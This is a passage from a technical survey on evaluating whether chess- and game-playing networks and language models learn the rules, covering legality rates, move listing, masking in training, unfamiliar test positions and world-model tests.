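If the model had kept its error rates from the first test and only the mix of situations had changed, it would have made about 21 of these errors instead of 49. So the model applied the rule about check less reliably to moves that players had little reason to make. A test using only the pieces players moved would have missed most of this weakness.

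Each destination prompt names a piece that has a legal move, so these scores don't show whether the model would pick a piece that has none. To test that, an examiner would have to calculate the probability of every whole move from its two parts and rank all the moves.

### Asking for every legal move

A model that writes text can be asked to list the legal moves. The list is unranked and has no cutoff at R, so precision is the share of listed moves that are legal, and recall is the share of legal moves that are listed. The F1 score combines them as 2PC / (P + C), where P is precision and C is recall. Some tests of how a model represents the game also apply the terms precision and recall to sequences of moves.

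*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes MAV (multi-action-value), a Google DeepMind model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained only on text records of board games. For each position, a command in the prompt asked the model to list either a certain number of legal moves or all of them, with an estimated value for each. The training examples listed the moves in random order. With a fixed order, a model that skipped a move could not have added it later.

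| MAV's list of all legal moves | Lichess puzzles | Randomly generated boards |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| F1 score | 0.999 | 0.995 |

Schultz and colleagues generated these boards by choosing the number and type of pieces at random, so some could not arise in a legal game. The F1 score for these boards is lower than both precision and recall, which is impossible for a single list. They probably calculated each measure for every board and then took the mean. Even so, if every error had been one extra or missing move on a different board, the mean F1 would have been at least 0.997. A mean of 0.995 suggests that the list was badly wrong on a few boards, for example by leaving out most of the legal moves.

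MAV's near-perfect lists and the 85.6% of Toshniwal and colleagues' model measure different skills. MAV's training included complete lists of legal moves, from a collection of 3.1 billion chess positions, while the other model was trained only on the moves that players chose in up to 200,000 games. MAV's results show that a network can learn to list almost all legal moves when it is trained to do so.

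Dionisopoulos and colleagues gave general-purpose language models a smaller version of the task. The prompt shows a board and names one piece, and the model lists all of that piece's legal moves. The score is intersection over union, the number of moves in both the model's list and the true list divided by the number in either. If a rook has four legal moves and a model lists three of them and one illegal move, precision and recall are both 0.75, but the score is 3/5 = 0.6. For a single list, the score equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it is never higher than F1.

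They tested each model on 400 listing prompts and, separately, on 400 prompts that asked for one good move without supplying the legal ones:

| Model | Chosen move legal | Listing score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, before chess training | 8% | 0.26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% | 0.96 |
| Best 7B model, after supervised training | 54% | 0.52 |
| Best 7B model, after reinforcement learning | 98% | 0.87 |

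The last two rows are versions of Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct that Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained on chess. The final version chose legal moves slightly more often than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI, but was worse at listing them. Ranking the two models by legality rate alone would therefore give the wrong order for how well they know the full set of legal moves.

Another of their experiments separates the two skills more clearly. They trained a version of the same small model only to choose moves, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, its legality rate rose from 34% to 82%, but its listing score fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The share of "trivial" moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a king or rook, rose from 4% to 55%. The model had apparently learned to play moves that are usually legal without knowing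 much about the other pieces. The lower listing score is weaker evidence, since a model trained on one task may become worse at following the instructions for another. But if the higher legality rate had come from a better general grasp of the rules, the model's lists should also have improved.

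## What the training asked for: masking, untrained outputs and legal moves nobody plays

The models that listed legal moves best had trained on such lists, while most chess policies learn only from the moves a teacher chose. Two policies can therefore get different test results because their training targets differ, however well each has learned. Some training methods never adjust the scores a policy gives to illegal moves, and others lower the scores of legal moves that no good player would choose.

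A single training step on the ten-action position shows the difference. Let T(a|s) be the target probability of action a. If the teacher plays B, the target is 1 for B and 0 for everything else. Imitation training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ_a T(a|s) log M(a|s)

With a softmax output, reducing this loss changes each raw score in proportion to T(a|s) − M(a|s), so the score rises when T(a|s) is larger than M(a|s) and falls when it is smaller.

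| Action | Legal? | Probability | Imitating B | Imitating B, illegal actions masked in the loss | Training towards all legal actions equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −0.35 |
| B | yes | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.77 | +0.05 |
| C | no | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| D | yes | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.20 |
| E | no | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| F | yes | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.24 |
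| G to J, each | no | 0.0025 | −0.0025 | 0 | −0.0025 |

These numbers are pressures on the scores and not the exact changes, because the same network weights produce every score in every position.

### Masking the choice and masking the loss

Suppose a program applies a mask that removes the illegal actions just before it chooses one. The four legal actions had a total probability of 0.86, so dividing each by 0.86 raises A from 0.60 to about 0.70, and B, D and F to about 0.23, 0.06 and 0.01. The legality rate is then 100% whatever the network has learned. If the mask affects only the choice of action, an examiner with access to the raw scores can switch it off and run the ordinary tests.

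A mask inside the training loss has a more lasting effect. The loss has zero gradient with respect to the scores of the six illegal actions, so C's score changes only if updates to shared weights move it. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that this still gives a correct gradient for the masked policy, so it is a sound way to train a player. But the masked loss depends only on the differences between legal scores. Subtracting 10 from all four legal scores would leave the loss unchanged, but the unmasked policy would then sample an illegal action more than 99.9% of the time.

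### Where AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and MuZero use the rules

All three programs choose moves with a tree search, which explores continuations from the current position and uses the policy to decide where to look. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three uses of the rules in AlphaZero's search: working out the position after each move, masking illegal moves at every position in the tree, and recognising the end of the game. The paper's program, MuZero, replaces all three with a learned model and masks illegal moves only at the root of the tree, which is the current position.

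Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero can do without a mask deeper in the tree because its network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games. This explanation applies to any move absent from those games, legal or not. The moves MuZero actually plays are legal by construction, so its success at chess and Go isn't evidence that it ranks legal moves above illegal ones. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined its search trees in Gomoku, a game of placing stones in a row, and found illegal continuations, including a stone on an occupied point and moves after the game had ended. The share of positions beyond the end of the game grew as the end approached and as the search got larger, but MuZero still played at a superhuman level.

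Silver and colleagues do not say whether AlphaZero's mask also applies inside the loss. Contributors to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, disagreed about what to do. Hanan (2018) asked in *Learning to favor legal moves*, a thread on the project's forum, whether the network was getting better at choosing legal moves or only at ordering them. Alexander Lyashuk replied that the project trained illegal moves towards zero probability, and that the network gave them so little probability that the mask would rarely matter in play.

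Another contributor objected that this wasted some of the network's capacity to learn. Timeroot's (2018) bug report, *Policy network penalized incorrectly on invalid moves*, made the related complaint that without a mask in the loss, the policy's output reflects "How often is this move legal" as much as how good the move is. In the forum thread, Trevor G warned that with a masked loss, a move that is rarely legal might have a noisy score when it is legal. Trevor G also suggested that training a network to score illegal moves low might help it understand the board, and had found some evidence for both sides in small experiments with Othello and Connect Four.

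Some later networks were trained with a masked loss. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained networks on self-play games and masked illegal moves in the softmax to make training more stable. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), a study that uses Leela's 1,858-move vocabulary, applies the same mask during fitting, validation and evaluation, so its results can't show whether the networks have learned the rules.

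| Program | Where it masks illegal moves | Direct effect of training on their scores |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | At every position in the search | Lowers them, unless the loss is masked too |
| Leela Chess Zero in 2018 | In play | Lowers them |
| Leela-style networks of 2024 | In the softmax, including during training | None |
| MuZero | At the root of the search | Lowers them |

An unmasked test could therefore give very different results for two Leela networks of similar strength.

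### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón tested what happens when a policy trained with a mask has to act without it. Their agents played µRTS, a small real-time strategy game, and earned points by harvesting resources for up to 200 steps. An action had eight parts, including the unit to command, the type of action and the direction. The mask covered only the unit to command and the unit to attack.

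| Map | Points with the mask | Points without it | Choices of an invalid unit per game, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 63.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 128.8 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165.1 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150.1 |

They conclude that the agents could still behave usefully, and a comparison with chance supports this. On the largest map, usually only two of the 576 squares held a unit that the agent could command, so a random choice would be valid about 0.35% of the time. The agents chose a valid square in roughly a quarter of their steps, even though masked training had not directly lowered the scores of invalid squares. Training had probably given higher scores to the few squares where a worker was often useful.

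Agents that trained without a mask but lost points for invalid actions had the opposite profile. On the 16 × 16 map, those with a penalty of 0.01 chose an invalid unit only 0.02 times per game but earned one point. Ranked by legality rate, they would have placed far above the agents that trained with a mask and earned 17 points after it was removed.

Removing the mask hurt performance much more in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents on Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration with 43 actions. The strongest type of agent, trained with a mask, scored 45.6 with it and −0.9 when it was removed. The same type scored 43.9 when trained without a mask. The mask covered whole actions instead of two parts out of eight, which may explain why performance fell so far.

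Zabounidis and colleagues also compared the network's activations between states where an action was valid and states where it was invalid. Under masked training, the correlation between the two sets of activations stayed at about 0.8 or higher, so the network had hardly learned to distinguish valid from invalid actions. The researchers then added outputs that learned to predict which actions were valid. The correlation fell to about 0.4, and the agent scored 43.2 when it used its own predictions as the mask. An examiner could measure the precision and recall of these outputs, but this would test the predictor and not the policy's ranking.

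Training without a mask caused a different problem. While an action is invalid in every state the agent has visited, each training step lowers the action's score. Because all states share the same weights, the score also falls in states where the action would be valid. In Craftax, the probability of descending a staircase when standing on one fell from 1/43 (about 0.023) to below 0.0001 early in training, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. During that time the policy would have failed any practical test of completeness. This resembles Timeroot's complaint, since the policy had learned that the action was usually invalid before it learned when it was valid.

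### Values for legal moves only

Ruoss and colleagues measured legality for two kinds of network trained on the same chess games, one to estimate the value of a move and the other to imitate Stockfish's choice. They tested the networks on 1,000 random boards from each of three sources, without the mask that their programs normally use in play.

| Share of top moves that were legal | Openings | Puzzles | Ordinary games |
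|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on move values | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Network trained to imitate | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The value network takes a board and one move as input and predicts the player's chance of winning after that move. Stockfish supplied the training values and gives none for illegal moves, so the network was never trained on them. Finding the top move without masking illegal moves therefore means comparing about 30 trained values with more than 1,900 untrained ones.

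On openings and ordinary games, the network did worse than the 1.5% expected by chance, probably because the move with the highest value is chosen. Opening positions are usually balanced, so even the best legal moves have values near 50%, and one illegal move with a higher stray value outranks them. In many puzzles, one legal move wins outright and has a value close to 100%, which a stray value is less likely to exceed. This may explain the 10.5%.

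The value network agreed with Stockfish more often than the imitator did when both chose among legal moves. It could hardly estimate a move's value well without some grasp of how the opponent's pieces can reply, so it may have learned much about the rules that its scores for illegal moves don't show. Ruoss and colleagues say that measuring legality "only really makes sense" for the imitator, whose results show that a network of this kind can learn to choose legal moves when its training includes that task.

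Their third kind of network values whole boards instead of moves. A program generates every board that a legal move can reach, and the policy picks the one that is worst for the opponent. Illegal moves never get a score, so the network's own legality rate is undefined.

### Legal moves that good players avoid

Unmasked imitation does train the scores of illegal moves, but it also lowers the scores of many legal ones. When the teacher plays B in the ten-action position, training lowers the scores of both the illegal C and the legal F. If F gives away the queen and no player ever chooses it, its target probability is zero, the same as C's. Cross-entropy is lowest when M(a|s) equals T(a|s), so a perfect imitator would give both moves zero probability, and the loss would not favor ranking F above C. If the teacher is an engine that always picks the same move in a given position, every other legal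 move there also has a target probability of zero.

By this argument, low recall or R-precision doesn't show that a policy is ignorant of the rules. Balogh and Jelasity go further, saying that training a model to predict the next move in well-played games doesn't let it distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones. Toshniwal and colleagues give a similar reason for the gap between their model's legality rate and its R-precision.

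A policy that can't distinguish a blunder from an illegal move has learned what people play without separating it from what the rules allow. Bishops move the same way in every position, but a bishop move that loses a piece in one position may be the best move in another. A network that had learned how bishops move could apply that rule everywhere, while one that has learned only which bishop moves are common may make mistakes where the usual moves are unavailable.

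There is evidence that imitation need not have this effect. Mészáros and colleagues followed their network through training on Stockfish's choices. It first learned to produce a single legal move, and later learned to give all the legal moves in a position higher probabilities than the illegal ones, which it did almost perfectly by the end. The loss did not require this for moves that Stockfish never chose. But the network could not always predict Stockfish's choice, so it had to spread probability over several candidates, and using the rules for how pieces move is an efficient way to find plausible candidates in millions of positions.

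Balogh and Jelasity are therefore right that imitation doesn't require a network to distinguish unpopular legal moves from illegal ones, but wrong if they mean that imitation prevents it from learning to do so. A high ranking score is good evidence that an imitator has learned the rules, because copying popular moves would not by itself rank unpopular legal moves above illegal ones. A low score may reflect faithful imitation, but it could also result from too few games or too little training.

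An examiner can reduce the ambiguity by having an engine evaluate the legal moves that rank below illegal ones. Imitation is a plausible explanation if they are all blunders, but not if many are reasonable. The examiner can also test positions with only one legal move. A policy that relies on habit should do worse when that move is one players normally avoid, such as walking the king towards the centre of a crowded board, than when it is a common one.

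### Changing the test or the training

One remedy is to leave out legal moves that players never choose. The examiner collects the moves played in a large set of games and checks whether the policy ranks them above the illegal ones. If players have chosen A, B and D but never F, the ten-action position has 18 pairs of a played action and an illegal one. The policy orders 17 of them correctly, so its AUROC rises from 0.875 to 0.944. But R-precision falls from 0.75 to 0.67, because R is now 3 and the illegal C is among the top three.

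This makes the test fairer to a policy trained by imitation, but the policy can do well just by reproducing common moves. It also leaves out the unpopular moves that would show whether the policy applies the rules generally. The data are also limited, because most positions after the opening occur in only one game, with only one recorded move.

Training on random legal games removes the preference for good moves from the training data. If each player picks uniformly among R legal moves, the average target is 1/R for every legal move and zero for every illegal one. In the ten-action position, that means 0.25 each for A, B, D and F, the same target as in the last column of the first table. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on such games, and Balogh and Jelasity made sets of 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random chess games. Results from a network trained this way show that its design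 can learn the rules from examples of legal play, but they don't show whether a network trained on human games has done so. Random games also lead to positions unlike those in human games.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained models with all of a position's legal moves as the target, instead of one legal move sampled at random. Their models output a move in parts, so the target is uniform at each step, first over the squares of pieces that can move, then over the chosen piece's destinations and, for a promotion, over the four possible new pieces. Whole moves can therefore have different target probabilities. If White can move only a king with one legal move and a queen with 20, the target is 0.5 for the king move and 0.025 for each queen move. A threshold for completeness should take this into account.

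The method needs a rule program to supply the targets, so a good score shows that the network can learn the rules when training gives it the complete answers, but not that it could have inferred them from games. The method doesn't guarantee soundness either, since none of the models trained this way was sound.

The table below assumes that the examiner removes any mask before testing, except where it says otherwise.

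| Training | Legality rate and illegal probability | Ranking legal above illegal moves | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with the mask left on during the test | 100% and zero by construction | Perfect by construction | Meaningful, but gives no bound on unmasked legality |
| Illegal moves masked in the loss | Scores for illegal moves are untrained | Scores for illegal moves are untrained | Meaningful with the mask on |
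| Values of legal moves only | Scores for illegal moves are untrained | Not meaningful, though the order among legal moves is | Meaningful with the mask on |
| Imitation of good play, no mask in the loss | Meaningful | A high score is informative, a low one ambiguous | Meaningful |
| Random legal games | Meaningful | Meaningful | Not meaningful, because the teacher has no preferences |
| All legal moves equally | Meaningful | Meaningful, as is a test of completeness | Not meaningful, because there is no preferred move |

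## Legality in unfamiliar positions

Even if training has given every illegal move a meaningful score, a legality rate describes the policy and the test positions together. Suppose an examiner sorts the test positions into kinds, such as positions with and without check. If kind g makes up a share w_g of the test, and the policy moves illegally in a share e_g of those positions, then:

illegal rate = Σ_g w_g e_g

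The error rates e_g depend on the policy, but the examiner chooses the shares w_g. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* reports both for boards with randomly placed pieces. With moderate reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) moved illegally on 21.9% of the boards where its king was in check and on 0.9% of the others. Random placement put the king in check on 54% of boards, so the overall illegal-move rate was about 12%. Only 0.4% of the study's common opening positions had a king in check. With that share and the same two error rates, the overall rate would have been about 1%.

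Whether a position is unfamiliar depends on the policy's training. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained versions of a small language model to name the best move and tested them on the same 600 positions from checkmate puzzles. A version trained on 13.3 million other puzzle positions gave a legal move 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for a version trained on 54,681 positions from games between copies of Stockfish. Tang attributes the gap to the kind of positions in the training data. But the weaker version also trained on less than a two-hundredth as many positions and saw each of them thousands of times, so it may have memorised the answers. Telling these explanations apart would require training sets of equal size.

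### Building harder test sets

| Test set | How to build it | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal play | Pick each move at random from the legal ones | Checks become more common |
| Random placement | Put pieces on random squares | About half the boards have a king in check |
| Unusual material | Keep boards with some feature, such as a second queen, out of training and test on them | Many come late in the game and have few legal moves |
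| Shuffled start | Rearrange the pieces behind the pawns | Only pawns and knights can move |
| Rare rules | Choose positions where a rule such as *en passant* decides whether a move is legal | Examples are scarce, so intervals are wide |
| Rule variant | Change a rule or the aim of the game | A policy with no input for the rules cannot know about the change |

Each method changes more than familiarity, so a lower score on such a set doesn't by itself show that unfamiliarity caused the drop. Rare rules allow the closest control. If a policy reads FEN, the examiner can leave every piece in place and change only the field for castling rights. The two inputs are almost identical, but castling is legal in only one, so a policy that has learned the rule should stop castling when the right is removed.

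A test can also remove a cue that usually signals that a rule applies. Published game records mark a checking move with a plus sign. Prince, a blogger, describes a project by Jon Kutasov and David Steinberg on ChessGPT, a small network trained on about 16 million such records. When they deleted the plus sign from positions with check, the network had nearly a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move. It had apparently relied on the sign instead of detecting check from the positions of the pieces. The test is a little unfair, though, because a missing plus sign reliably meant no check in the training records.

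Variants that change a rule are well suited to testing language models, because the prompt can state the new rule. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, by Co and Konuganti, uses a variant with the usual board, pieces and notation, in which a capture also blows up the adjacent pieces. It selects positions where habits from standard chess conflict with the new rule. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave away 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances on such positions under atomic rules as under standard rules on the same boards. A comparison without this selection hid the difference. These figures measure move quality, but a legality test on a variant would need the same selection, because most moves are legal under both sets of rules.

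### Allie in random games

Zhang and colleagues trained Allie on 91 million games between people, then tested it on positions from other human games and from games in which both sides played random legal moves.

| Test positions | Top move legal | Illegal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Human games, king in check | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Random games | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Random games, king in check | 96.6% | 4.1% |

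In their main text, Zhang and colleagues write that Allie gives only 0.2% of its probability to illegal moves when the king is in check. Their full results show that this figure covers human games, and that the figure for random games is 4.1%. The 0.2% is hard to reconcile with the last row, where 3.4% of the top moves are illegal. If it applied there, Allie would give illegal moves an average of at most 0.2 / 3.4, or about 6%, of its probability in the positions where its top move is illegal. Every legal move would then need a probability below 6%, so there would have to be at least 16 of them, and a player in check rarely has that many.

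Neither check nor random play caused many errors alone, but the combination did. This is hard to see in the 99.9% legality rate for random games because check is rare. Allowing for rounding, at most 0.15% of top moves in random games were illegal, so at most about 4.5% of the positions in those games can have involved check. Those positions could account for all the illegal moves.

The ±0.0 margin of error printed for the 96.6% is probably a mistake. A margin that small would require about 500,000 positions, but the ±0.2 margin for the illegal probability in the same row implies at most about 67,000.

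Zhang and colleagues conclude that Allie has learned the rules and "generalizes reasonably well" to unusual positions. The results support this, since a policy that had learned how the pieces move but not the rule about check would choose illegal moves most of the time when its king was attacked. But Allie follows that rule less reliably in games that no person would play. Its only input is the list of moves, so some of the errors may come from computing the pieces' positions incorrectly after a strange sequence.

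### Boards that a network never saw in training

Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter network that reads the board in FEN, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position. They used the roughly 528 million boards collected by Ruoss and colleagues, after removing about 2.5 million on which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both situations require a pawn promotion. This exclusion is stricter than leaving out one of Othello's four openings, because none of the remaining boards is a symmetric equivalent of a board where a player has two queens.

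For most kinds of position, the network was tested on 1,000 boards. For Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns under certain restrictions, it was tested on all 959 non-standard starting positions.

| Test positions | Top move legal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% |
| Ordinary test boards | 100% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of material | 99.60% |
| Game boards with extra pieces of one type | 97.20% |
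| Game boards with two bishops on the same colour | 97.60% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% |
| Starting positions shuffled without restrictions | 97.00% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.20% |
| Full games of Chess960 | 99.36% |
| Full games of Horde | 95.96% |

The network made four illegal moves on the puzzles and 28 on the game boards with extra pieces. Both sets contain material that was equally absent from training, so something else must explain the difference. One candidate is the number of legal moves. At least ten were available on 947 of the puzzles, 886 of the ordinary test boards and only 543 of the game boards with extra pieces. A side with few legal moves is often in check or has almost no pieces left, and in such positions a move that is usually available may be illegal.

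The network's legality rate in Chess960 also depended on the positions tested, at 96.45% for starting positions and 99.36% for positions from full games. In the full games, Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so the network never had to move from the shuffled starting position.

Mészáros and colleagues count how often the network chose each pawn advance and how often it moved a knight in the starting positions. These counts add up to 925, exactly the number of legal moves it made, so the 34 illegal moves were neither pawn advances nor legal knight moves. If many of them were g1f3, a knight's move in the normal starting position, played with some other piece on g1, that would be good evidence of habit.

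In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network moved legally 94.74% of the time as White and 97.18% as Black. White's illegal moves cannot come from the rules about check, because White has no king to protect.

Check can't explain the errors on the crowded boards either. Black has only a king there, so White is never in check and no white piece is pinned. Apart from moving the white king next to the black one, an illegal move has to break a basic rule, such as the rule against landing on one's own piece. If the numbers of knights and rooks were spread evenly over their ranges, White had about 13 pieces on average. A policy that followed the knight's pattern of movement but disregarded its own pieces would then land a knight on one of the 12 others about 19% of the time (12 of the 63 other squares). The network's illegal rate was 9.8%,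 about half that. Its 90.2% legality is much less impressive compared with this baseline's 81% than with the roughly 3% expected from random choice over the whole vocabulary.

### Splitting the errors by rule

A piece is pinned when moving it would expose its own king to attack. In the puzzles with unfamiliar material, all four illegal moves were moves of pinned pieces. In one, the black queen could have given checkmate on g2, but leaving its square would have let the white queen capture Black's king.

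| Puzzles with unfamiliar material | Positions | Illegal top moves | Illegal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pinned piece | 342 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Without one | 658 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |

The error rate is therefore 1.2% in the 342 positions with a pin, where the rule applies, compared with 0.4% overall. With only four errors, the Wilson interval for the higher rate is wide, running from 0.5% to 3.0%. The pattern is still unlikely to be chance, because four errors placed at random among the 1,000 positions would all fall in those 342 only about 1.4% of the time.

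The weakness is probably greater than the 1.2% figure indicates, because a pin tests the policy only if the pinned piece has a move that would otherwise be strong. In many of the 342 positions, the best move may have belonged to another piece. A more sensitive test would use only positions where the pinned piece would have the best move if it were not pinned.

For each rule, a report should give the number of positions where the rule forbids a move that would otherwise be legal, and the number of top moves that break it. Probabilities can also be broken down this way. During training, Mészáros and colleagues measured the legality of the network's moves for each type of piece, using boards that held only the two kings and pieces of that type. They divided the total probability of the piece's legal moves by the total probability of all its moves, legal or not. This ratio does not depend on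 how often the policy chooses to move the piece, so a piece does not score lower just because it is rarely moved.

The examiner has to repeat the split for each test set. The Chess960 starting positions and the crowded boards contain no pins, yet the network's illegal rate was far higher there than on the puzzles. An examiner who looked only at the puzzles might wrongly conclude that pins were the network's only weakness.

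### Reusable rules or familiar patterns

Mészáros and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of compositional generalization, meaning that the network learned rules it can recombine on new boards. The 2026 conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, uses the phrase "robust rule-based reasoning". They also point to the order in which the network learned. At first it spread its probability almost evenly over all moves. On one puzzle they followed, the probability then concentrated on the network's own pieces, moved off a pawn that could not move, and finally settled on a knight. The network learned to choose one legal move before it learned to raise the total probability of all legal moves. It did so on familiar puzzles first and on unfamiliar ones soon after. Most of the change came in the first million of ten million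 training steps.

This sequence is weak evidence for reusable rules. Every training example moves one of the player's own pieces, so a network that learned only habits would also learn this early. The lag on unfamiliar boards is slight evidence against reusable rules, although those boards may just be harder. A high total probability for legal moves doesn't show that every unpopular legal move outranks every illegal one.

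*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* takes the opposite view, that an agent that has internalised the rules should become slower on strange boards but not less accurate, because the rules are the same in every position. It cites an experiment in which expert and novice players looked for checks on diagrams that showed the pieces as either the usual symbols or letters. Both groups erred less than 1% of the time with either notation. By this standard, the language models fail badly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash moved illegally in 0.2% of common opening positions, 8.2% of positions after ten random moves by each side, and 51.6% of positions with randomly placed pieces.

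Part of that rise comes from check. But GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves also rose in positions without check, from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with random placement. The experiment with human players is a poor guide here because it changed how the pieces looked, not how strange the positions were. People sometimes move a pinned piece, and few would conclude that they don't know the rule. So a drop in legality doesn't by itself show reliance on familiar patterns if the harder set also contains more checks, more pins or fewer legal moves.

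That defence applies to the four errors that the network of Mészáros and colleagues made on the puzzles. Those errors are barely evidence of a drop, since if error rates were equal on familiar and unfamiliar puzzles, all four would fall on the unfamiliar side one time in sixteen. The defence doesn't apply to the crowded boards or the shuffled starts, where the legal moves are simple and the network still made many more errors than on ordinary boards. The network seems to have learned rules general enough to work with material it had never seen, but it applies them less reliably as boards look less like its training data.

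Researchers could settle how much familiarity matters by training a second copy of the network on the full dataset, including the 2.5 million removed boards, and testing both copies on the same 1,000 boards with extra pieces. If the second copy also moved legally about 97% of the time, the difficulty of the boards would explain the drop. If it moved legally every time, the first copy's errors would come from unfamiliarity, and the idea of fully reusable rules would be wrong.

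Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial language model this way. For such models, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* proposes testing rare but reachable positions that match familiar ones in material and number of legal moves. The examiner should also match checks and pins. A model with reusable rules should then make illegal moves about equally often in both sets, while one that depends on familiar patterns should make more of them in the rare positions.

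## Legal next moves without a correct picture of the game

A policy can make legal moves in both familiar and unfamiliar positions without correctly tracking the state of the game, because different positions may allow the same next moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model that tracks nothing can have a nearly perfect legality rate. They propose tests that compare longer continuations of a game instead of single moves.

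### A model that ignores the board

Their example is a variant of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs. The game continues until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so a move is illegal only if its column is full. The model gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever moves have been played.

When no column is full, all seven moves are legal and the model's output is exactly right. Suppose that all combinations of column heights are equally likely. Each height can take n + 1 values, from 0 to n, and n of these leave room for another disc, so:

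Pr(no column is full) = (n / (n + 1))⁷

This is 99.3% for n = 1,000, but only 34% for n = 6, the height of an ordinary Connect-4 board. A single guess is more likely to be legal, with probability n / (n + 1), or 85.7% for n = 6, because only the guessed column needs room.

These figures weight every combination of heights equally, but in a game of random legal moves, the columns all fill near the end. By a rough calculation, the first of seven columns of height 1,000 fills after about 96% of the moves, so the model's output would be exactly right in about 96% of the positions.

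The example works because most of the vocabulary is legal most of the time. Random guessing gets a high legality rate in any game that seldom forbids an action, or does so only late in the game. In chess and Othello, however, most of the vocabulary is illegal in a typical position, so a legality rate of 99% requires a good deal of learning, though not necessarily a correct picture of the whole position.

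Chess has a milder form of the problem. Suppose one game begins g1f3 g8f6, and another begins the same way, but each side then moves a rook one square and back (h1g1 h8g8 g1h1 g8h8). The pieces now stand on the same squares in both games, and White has the same legal moves because the bishop on f1 prevents castling. But in the second game both sides have lost the right to castle kingside. This can't affect legality until the fifth move from here, counting both sides' moves. After e2e3 a7a6 f1e2 b7b6, for example, White can castle in the first game but not in the second. A policy that ignored the rook moves would pass every next-move test until then.

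### Exact prediction and nearly exact prediction

Next-move tests could in principle show whether a model has learned the rules. Vafa and colleagues say that a model *recovers* the rules if, after every valid history, it can generate all the continuations the rules allow, of any length, and no others. They prove that this is equivalent to *exact next-token prediction*, meaning that after every valid history the model gives positive probability to every legal move and zero probability to every illegal one.

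Recovery implies exact next-token prediction because a single move is a continuation of length one. For the converse, take any continuation a₁, a₂, …, a_k. The rules allow it if a₁ is legal now, a₂ is legal after a₁, and so on. The model can generate the continuation if it gives each of these moves a positive probability in turn. So if the model gives positive probability to exactly the legal moves at every position, it can generate exactly the continuations that the rules allow.

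The theorem requires much more than a high legality rate. At every reachable position, the full set of moves that the model treats as possible, not just its top choice, must include every legal move (completeness) and no illegal ones (soundness). A few exceptions can matter a great deal, because they may be the only positions where tracking the game makes a difference. In the Connect-4 variant with n = 1,000, the heights affect the next move only in the 0.7% of states with a full column, and the model is wrong in all of them.

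### Comparing continuations

The replacement tests draw on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about finite automata, which are systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two states some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect-4 boards that have the same legal next moves, but it takes at least four moves to tell them apart. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are possible from both.

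The *compression* test checks whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same position. For Othello it works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 random games and pick a board that at least two of them reached by different moves.
2. Let the model generate 30 continuations after the first history, using only moves with a probability above a threshold ε, here 0.01.
3. Check whether every move in these continuations also has a probability above ε after the second history.
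4. Count the pair as a failure if even one move does not.

In these tests, a model "accepts" a continuation if it gives each move a probability above a threshold ε. This threshold serves the same purpose as the one in the definition of completeness.

The *distinction* test uses two histories that lead to different positions. Its central concept is the boundary, the set of shortest continuations that are possible after the first history but not after the second. "Shortest" means that every earlier part of the continuation is possible after both. The rules define one boundary and the model's accepted continuations define another. Then:

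boundary recall = the share of the rules' boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second

boundary precision = the share of the model's boundary that the rules allow after the first history and forbid after the second

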